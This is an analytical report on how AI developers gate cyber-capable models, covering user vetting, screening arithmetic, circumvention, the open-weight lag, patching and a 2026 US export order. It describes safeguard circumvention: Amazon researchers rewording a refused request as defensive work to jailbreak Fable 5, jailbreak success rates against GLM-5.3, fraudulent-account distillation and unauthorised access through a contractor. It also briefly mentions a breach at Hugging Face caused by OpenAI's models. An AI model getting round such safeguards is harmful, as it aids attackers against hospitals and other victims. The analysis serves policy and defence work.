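The Cyber Verification Program approves users for security work, but Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier. They still apply, for example, when a hospital's security team asks Mythos 5.2 about viruses. This separation makes sense because a record of reporting software flaws is no evidence that someone can be trusted with pathogens.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program in its GPT-5 system card. It planned to vet institutions in the United States and give those it approved a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. It would consider the proposed use and the institution's biosafety and security controls.

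Vetting institutions makes more sense in biology than in software, where many skilled people work alone. Dangerous biological work usually needs a laboratory with managers and safety officers who can confirm what a researcher is doing. At many American institutions, a biosafety committee must also approve certain experiments in advance. An AI developer could ask to see that approval before relaxing its safeguards for a project, although an insider like the 2001 anthrax attacker could still pass these checks.

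### What a check can establish

A vetting process might establish any of four facts about a person who wants help attacking a hospital's network:

- Identity: they are the person named on the passport.
- Affiliation: they work for the security firm they claim to work for.
- Authorisation: the hospital has given them permission to test this network.
- Intent: they plan to report what they find, and not to sell it.

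None of these guarantees the next. An employee with a genuine passport and a real job may have no permission to access the hospital's network, and a tester with a signed contract may still plan to steal the patient records.

Current programmes check identity more thoroughly than anything else. Anthropic asks individuals for an original identity document and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI's hardware keys make it harder for a thief to take over an approved user's account. For organisations, both companies check the business and leave most decisions about individual staff to its administrators. Anthropic relies on a member organisation's word that it has done the required background checks. If one employee in a thousand would abuse the model, a Red Team member that filled all 75 places would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person.

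The evidence of affiliation required varies by tier. A company applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier can point to a recognised accreditation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Independent researchers can join the lowest tier without an employer, which is reasonable because many of them find important flaws in their spare time.

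Authorisation depends largely on the applicant's word. OpenAI allows members to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks company and government red teams, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance. Neither company's application instructions require members to submit proof of permission for each new target. The Specialized tier comes closer to requiring this, since applicants must show they are authorised to test the type of system involved.

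A stricter check is technically possible in some cases. Customers who link a cloud account to Anthropic's programme run a command that proves they administer the account. A developer could demand similar proof that a user controls a server before letting the model attack it. A hospital testing its own network could easily provide this proof, but a bug bounty hunter could not, because website owners who invite outsiders to look for flaws don't give them control of the site.

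OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to follow instructions about which systems it may touch. That should reduce accidents like the breach at Hugging Face. But the user tells the model the limits of a test, so a thief can list the victim's network as permitted.

No current programme can verify intent in advance. Applicants describe their planned work, and the developer watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the description. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

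### Ten malicious applicants among ten thousand

The most obvious way approval could reduce risk is by screening out malicious applicants. How well this works depends on how often the check misses malicious applicants, how often it rejects legitimate ones, and how rare malicious applicants are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

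The check stops nine malicious applicants and admits one. It also rejects about 500 of the 9,990 honest applicants and admits about 9,490. The malicious share therefore falls from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,500 approved users. In general, with *m* malicious and *n* honest applicants, a catch rate *c* and a false refusal rate *r*, the malicious share of those admitted is

*m*(1 − *c*) / [*m*(1 − *c*) + *n*(1 − *r*)]

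This is a large improvement, but most of the applicants rejected to achieve it were honest. Only nine of the roughly 509, or less than 2%, were malicious. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and a developer would be wrong to treat rejected applicants as suspects.

The 90% catch rate also depends on the assumption that malicious applicants don't prepare. A criminal group could recruit a qualified tester, or build a record of reporting real flaws before it applies. One of Anthropic's routes into the Red Team tier is open to small firms that have been registered for a year, advertise their services, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. A lone thief would find that expensive, but an intelligence service could set up several such firms. Publishing the criteria helps honest applicants but also shows attackers what to prepare.

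If preparation lowers the catch rate to 50%, five malicious applicants get in and make up about 1 in 1,900 approved users. At 20%, eight get in and the share is about 1 in 1,200. If the catch rate falls to 5%, equal to the false refusal rate, the share returns to 1 in 1,000 and the check only makes the programme smaller.

Repeated applications weaken screening in a similar way. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a malicious applicant who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of getting in. Anthropic's seven-day wait would stretch those attempts over about six weeks. Reapplying would also help honest applicants, whose chance of being wrongly rejected twice in a row would be only 1 in 400. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a reviewer can compare a new application with the old one.

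Counting how many malicious applicants are caught can also exaggerate the harm that screening prevents, because those who get through are likely to be the most capable. Suppose nine of ten malicious applicants are amateurs who would each do $100,000 of damage, and the tenth is a professional who would do $10 million. A check that stops the amateurs but admits the professional would catch 90% of the malicious applicants and prevent about 8% of the harm.

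### What the companies have disclosed

Neither company's guide to its programme gives figures for applications, rejections, revocations or misuse by approved users, so the guides provide no real rates to replace the invented ones. A rejection rate alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that rejects 5% of applicants might be stopping every criminal or none.

Anthropic says in its guide that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. OpenAI says in its guide that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue members, whom it asked to reapply. OpenAI apologised, but did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

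None of Anthropic's misuse cases up to August 2026 involved Mythos. This is mildly encouraging about Glasswing, whose members Anthropic had chosen itself. It doesn't help much in judging the Cyber Verification Program, because that program covered Opus and Sonnet at the time.

The companies have published more about what approved defenders achieve. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Claims Journal reported, and Anthropic's scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 had been rated high or critical severity. The partner total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater.

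Those results are good evidence that a head start helped the organisations that received it, but not that vetting kept attackers out, since the partners would have found the same flaws if everyone had been given the model. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it, and in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

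### Losing anonymity

Approval can also discourage misuse by people who pass every check. A security consultant who has shown a company their passport knows that the company can connect their name to anything they ask the model to do. If they misuse it, they could lose their access and their career, and possibly go to prison, while a thief with an anonymous account risks only having to open another one.

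The effect should be strongest for people who have something to lose and live in a country whose police will act. It could therefore deter some insiders whom screening misses, such as a tester tempted to sell one valuable flaw. But someone using another person's identity may feel safer than an anonymous user, because suspicion will fall on that other person.

OpenAI's terms for trusted access also let it require an organisation to cover claims that other people bring against OpenAI because of prohibited use of the organisation's approved credentials. The usual limits on the organisation's liability don't apply, although some government bodies are exempt. A bank that could face an unlimited bill has a strong reason to supervise its staff. But the clause protects OpenAI, and doesn't itself entitle the victim of an attack to anything. A small consultancy with few assets also couldn't pay for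 a major breach, which is the weakness Shavell identified in relying on liability.

Nobody can observe deterrence directly, because a person who decides against misuse looks the same as one who never considered it. Some of the people who were deterred may also have decided to commit the same crime with a model that is available without identity checks.

### Tracing misuse

If deterrence fails, a verified identity can help investigators find the person responsible. Suppose Anthropic's monitoring catches an approved user stealing data from a hospital. The company can cut off the account at once and, if the police become involved, give them the user's name. With an anonymous account, it might have only an email address and a stolen payment card.

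Tracing an attack to a user is much harder when the investigation starts with the victim. An exploit found on a hospital's server isn't labeled with the model that wrote it or the user who requested it. Investigators would need to suspect a particular developer and ask it to search its records. Approving users one by one narrows the search if few people had access to the necessary capability, but not if several models could have produced the same code.

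The developer also needs records to search. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its retention requirement and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems under their own control. OpenAI's members can request that the company retain no data, though projects that use GPT-6 Cyber generally need a separate form of safety processing. These exceptions protect confidential work. A bank, for example, has good reason not to want another company to hold a list of its unpatched flaws. But the exceptions can also leave investigators with less evidence.

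OpenAI ran into this conflict in autumn 2026. Johnson reported that the company had told Daybreak Blue members it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. This angered members, who feared that OpenAI would use their work to train products that competed with them. OpenAI later clarified that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. Defenders who don't trust such a promise may keep their most sensitive work off the platform, so monitoring can drive away some of the people the programme exists to help.

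### A stricter default for everyone else

The fourth benefit of approval is that a developer can block much more for the general public once defenders can apply for an exception. If it has no way to recognise defenders, every tightening of its filters restricts them too, so it will be reluctant to tighten very far.

Anthropic's public models already work this way. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says their safeguards are conservative and block most cyber work, while Anthropic continues to reduce false alarms for secure coding. Ordinary users can still ask for help reviewing their own source code, but writing an exploit generally requires approval. A thief who won't show a passport to get that approval can use only the restricted version.

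The same invented applicants show why this may matter more than screening. Suppose all 10,000 want help with exploits and nobody gets around the safeguards.

| Policy | Honest people with access | Malicious people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | 9,990 | 10 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Block by default, approve individuals | About 9,490 | 1 |

Whether approving users one by one makes the world safer depends on whether it replaces open access or a complete block. Compared with open access, it keeps out nine of the ten malicious users but wrongly refuses about 500 legitimate ones. Compared with a complete block, it increases the risk by admitting one malicious user but helps thousands of defenders. The two companies have partly replaced both policies. Their programmes relaxed safeguards for people whom the filters had been obstructing, and many security workers got access to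 the most capable models only because an approval process existed.

Anthropic once said that a general release of Mythos-level hacking skills had to wait for safeguards that no developer had yet built. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that these safeguards must be strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to leave legitimate work alone. An approval programme makes the precision requirement easier to meet, because some of the people whom an imprecise filter blocks can get an exemption. It doesn't make the safeguards any better at stopping misuse. A thief who can jailbreak the public model has no reason to apply, so even a perfect check on applicants won't stop them.

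Anthropic offers products for defenders who would never get through an application, such as a school with no security staff. These products give users the results of the model's work without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or a security alert. Anthropic's Claude Security service, for example, uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, and a person must approve each patch.

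This kind of product limits what malicious customers can do, even if nobody has identified them as malicious. Professionals who need to attack a network to test it would still need approval, and a list of flaws in someone else's code would still be useful to a thief. But an organisation that only wants its software repaired can receive a finished patch without most of the difficulty of proving its good intentions.

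## How far do circumvention and substitutes undo a restriction?

A thief who is denied access to Anthropic's hacking models may still circumvent the restriction by using someone else's account or a jailbreak. The thief may also substitute a model that nobody restricts. A developer can fight circumvention by closing accounts and repairing safeguards, but it can do nothing about a model that another company has published for download.

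### Getting in without approval

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that about 40 organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had also gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one member's work as a third-party contractor helped the group get in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported this account. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) questioned whether the limited rollout had worked, and its headline noted that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

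Vetting an organisation evidently doesn't cover everyone who works for its suppliers. The damage was still much smaller than a public release could have caused, because the group was small, reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, and depended on a connection that Anthropic could close. But two weeks is long enough to find and save many exploits, and a criminal gang with the same access would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

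Once enough people hold credentials, some leakage is almost certain. Suppose 5,000 people have approved accounts, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of lending, selling or losing theirs. The chance of at least one leak in a year is over 99%, and the expected number is five. Five extra users matter little for ordinary crime if the restriction keeps out thousands, but even one could be too many if the system can help someone make a pandemic pathogen.

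AI companies have accused their rivals of circumvention on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said the accounts had collected more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported this. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions too. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has since accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

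These accusations come from competitors and a government in a trade dispute. But if the numbers are right, a rule based on location does little to stop a company with money and staff. The figures are weaker evidence against individual approval, because ordinary accounts don't require the checks that Anthropic's Red Team tier does, and faking a business and a record of past work 24,000 times would be far harder than opening that many ordinary accounts.

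People who get around a restriction can also create a substitute for the restricted model by training another model on its answers. Someone using a stolen account loses access when the developer closes the account, but a company that has trained its own model this way keeps whatever that model has learned. If the company publishes the weights, everyone else can use the model too.

A jailbreak doesn't require an approved account. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple jailbreaks on Claude models and on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The jailbreaks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the Claude models that had safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and their result doesn't rule out that a cleverer or more persistent attack would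 succeed. But it suggests that jailbreaking Claude now takes more effort than using GLM-5.3.

### How far open-weight models trail

Rival hosted models such as GPT-5.5 can also be substitutes, but OpenAI could add safeguards to GPT-5.5 and close a criminal's account, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. The open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and in an open-weight one, is therefore a better guide to how long a restriction can matter.

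Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag as the number of days between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

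Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* averages the lag on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its figure on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own challenges and simulated networks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index.

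| Estimate | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | General, by length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models trail closed models by more on hacking than in general. But NIST found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The model matched a closed model from February on hacking, but only one from December 2025 overall. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on separate hacking challenges and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though it considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than challenges.

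A developer can also train a model to do well on a published test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Estimates that rely on public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

Open-weight models' lag in cyber skills has probably shrunk. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, but warned that the newer figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. None of these estimates measures biology separately, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other skills. NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, but that result measures the model's safeguards, not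 how much it knows.

### A substitute for Mythos Preview

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai at first gave it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but then published the weights. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

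Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 only partly matches Mythos Preview. The security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is also longer than the time between the two models. GLM-5.3 may be as good as Mythos Preview at building an exploit but worse at completing a whole attack.

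*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no safeguard interrupted it. The attacker could read a file on a victim's computer if the victim just opened a web page. Each working attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

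Ament and colleagues note that this kind of attack used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. GLM-5.3 removed the need for special access, but other obstacles remained. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000, including building a test environment. About $100,000 more spent on attacking Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

### What a delay is worth

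A restriction can deny attackers a skill only until a comparable unrestricted model appears. What happens then depends on how much defenders have repaired. If half of the remaining flaws disappear every *h* days, and the substitute arrives after *L* days, the share of flaws still open to attack is

2^(−*L*/*h*)

If the substitute arrives after 120 days and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, 25% of the flaws are still there when it arrives. If repairing half takes 240 days, 71% are. Delaying the substitute by 60 more days would reduce these figures to 12.5% and 59%. A government that wants safer hospitals may therefore gain more from helping them patch faster than from prolonging the restriction.

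Restrictions can still be useful after the few months of lag because developers keep releasing better models. Each restriction eventually stops mattering, but a company that restricts every new model can keep most attackers several months behind defenders. This works only while the company stays ahead, because if an open-weight developer reaches a new capability first, there is no closed model to restrict.

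Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a lead tends to recur. Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, a trend that Toner also describes and that they call the "access effect". But better chips and training methods also let the biggest spenders train stronger models than before (the "performance effect"). These spenders will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before it spreads, which gives society some warning.

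Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time that this warning provides. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. Even if nobody prepares, a delay spares the people whom attackers would have robbed in the meantime, but it doesn't reduce the eventual danger. The stronger argument for a temporary restriction depends on defenders using the time, and the release of Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether they do.

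### Patching during the head start

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the restricted release. Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for the scan:

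- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- People had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

That is a patching rate of 14%. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious, so the patches covered about 2% of the serious flaws it thought it had found. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, when less serious flaws are included, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

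The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the results unconvincing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already explained that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason for a delay, but outsiders had to take most of the results on trust while they were deciding whether the restriction was justified.

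The low patching rate has several explanations. The software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers patch without an announcement, so Anthropic probably missed some repairs. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked the company to send its findings more slowly. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that already have a patch, it is a poor guide to how long the hundreds still waiting will take.

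Normal disclosure and patching were too slow for a head start this short. A maintainer who received a report on 22 May had 90 days, until 20 August, to fix the flaw, and GLM-5.3 came out that month. Users then had to install the patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but had not yet told the maintainers about them, so the 90 days for those had not begun.

Organisations that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, included more than five times the usual number of patches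 in one release.

However, defenders didn't always need the restricted model. Anthropic's Claude Security service used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly because businesses were repairing their own code. The patches show how much defenders can do when they have staff and control of the software. They are also evidence that giving maintainers a better model for finding flaws wouldn't have ended the shortage of patches in open-source projects.

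Publishing a patch can put people who don't install it in more danger. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws they fixed. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on the same weakness in the release process. A head start that produces thousands of patches will help large companies that update automatically more than a small clinic that updates once a year. The clinic could be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws, although attackers with a good enough model would probably have found some of them anyway.

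The May figures show that finding flaws had stopped being the main difficulty within weeks, though not how many flaws were still open when GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic's admission in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough is consistent with this. The restriction gave useful time to software makers that could act on it. Volunteer maintainers would have got more out of the same four months if they had also had money and people to write patches.

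### Which attackers a restriction slows

Critics argue that access restrictions barely slow a determined attacker, who can borrow an account, set up a false business, or run an open-weight model with no developer watching. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy. AI agents that criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once, so a freely available model may matter more than a better one that few people can use.

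There is some evidence for this view. Even without Mythos, researchers could already find many of the bugs it found, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated company attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

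Supporters answer that the goal of security is rarely to stop everyone. Software makers have long accepted that they can't eliminate exploits. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says they aim to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with nearly unlimited budgets can afford them. By that standard, a restriction works if it adds enough cost and trouble to deter people with little money, skill or patience, even if an intelligence service can still get around it.

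The supporters are right that many would-be attackers give up easily, but a restriction won't deter them if there is an easy way around it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, someone without approval could not download an equivalent. By October they could download GLM-5.3, though they still needed the hardware or a hosting company, and enough skill to set up an attack. These obstacles will delay novices for longer than the lag between models suggests. But they will shrink suddenly if someone skilled publishes a setup tool that everyone else can copy.

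State-backed teams and well-funded criminals can build their own tools around an open-weight model, and a few months without the best closed model may not hinder them much. A restriction can still limit how many targets they attack at once if the closed model is much faster or more reliable. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for skilled attackers who need only one break-in, and weaker for those who want thousands.

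Defenders can use the substitutes too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach that OpenAI's models caused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

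Policy has mostly addressed the models that are easiest to restrict. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk but doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. Such a review may lengthen defenders' head start when a closed model is ahead, but it doesn't address open-weight models, which criminals without approved access are most likely to use.

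## What happened when the US government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went beyond voluntary review and issued an order barring foreign nationals from using two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The government lifted the order after 18 days.

### The voluntary framework

President Donald Trump had signed the executive order behind the voluntary framework on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models were skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access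 to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help select those partners.

Trump's order stated that its section on model releases did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. But the Commerce Department already had separate powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, about seven weeks before the framework was due. The administration and AISI had reviewed Fable 5, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials had not objected.

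### Three days on sale

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They reworded a request the model had refused to make it look like ordinary defensive work, then carried out several further steps by hand. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June. Fortune (2026) reported that he raised it on a call about something else, while Politico's source said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

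The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Officials said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model. A person close to Anthropic denied that the government had begged, and said it had only given the company a 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat.

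The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic would have needed a licence even to give access to a French engineer in its own US offices, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country.

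Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. The company's other models remained available.

### A gradual return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing.

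OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as the partial restoration, but only to about 20 customers. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) says the administration approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is vaguer, saying that the company limited the release at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI objected to making this process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

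The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the process as a "collaborative back and forth", although he had told employees it was not sustainable in the long term.

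| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General release | Selected partners | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | Suspended | Suspended | Not released |
| 26 to 30 June | Suspended | More than 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 to 8 July | General release | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| From 9 July | General release | Approved US organisations | General release |

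The limit on Sol delayed a new release, and users could keep working with GPT-5.5 in the meantime. The order against Anthropic, by contrast, removed models that people had already started using, with a few hours' notice at most.

### Which danger did the order address?

Freifeld reported that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to the Bloomberg report, Lutnick didn't explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary.

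Officials who spoke to reporters emphasised the jailbreak. They reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also acted because they suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

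These dangers need different remedies. A jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality, so the direct remedy is a better safeguard. If a Chinese group was using Mythos, Anthropic needed to find out how it got access and close its accounts. A nationality rule is most relevant to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic already prohibited access from China. A spy who had evaded that rule with a false identity could probably evade a nationality check the same way.

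The jailbreak also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given selected partners that model with fewer safeguards, so they didn't need a jailbreak. The suspicion about Chinese access would be a better reason for including it, but the government published no evidence for that suspicion when it imposed the controls.

### Whom it targeted and whom it reached

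Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet he barred nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. The ban therefore applied to a German hospital as well as a Russian intelligence service, but not to an American extortionist.

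Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, which closed that gap by accident. The suspension stopped both the extortionist and American hospitals from using Fable 5. It therefore blocked attackers more completely than the order required, but it also disrupted everyone else more.

The order did not stop all use of Mythos-class models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. That is an odd result for a measure against hostile intelligence services, since ENISA works to defend American allies.

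It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because someone who asks a hosted model a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. The department could reply that access eventually gives the technology away through distillation, but its rules don't treat access to all software that can be reverse engineered as giving away the technology. A letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), said the order appeared to be a "significant new application" of export powers. At least one company filed a lawsuit on 23 June.

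### The same results from weaker models

Barred users could still use many other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all three could find the software flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

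If that is right, the reported results added almost no risk. But Anthropic had a strong interest in finding this, because its newest products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

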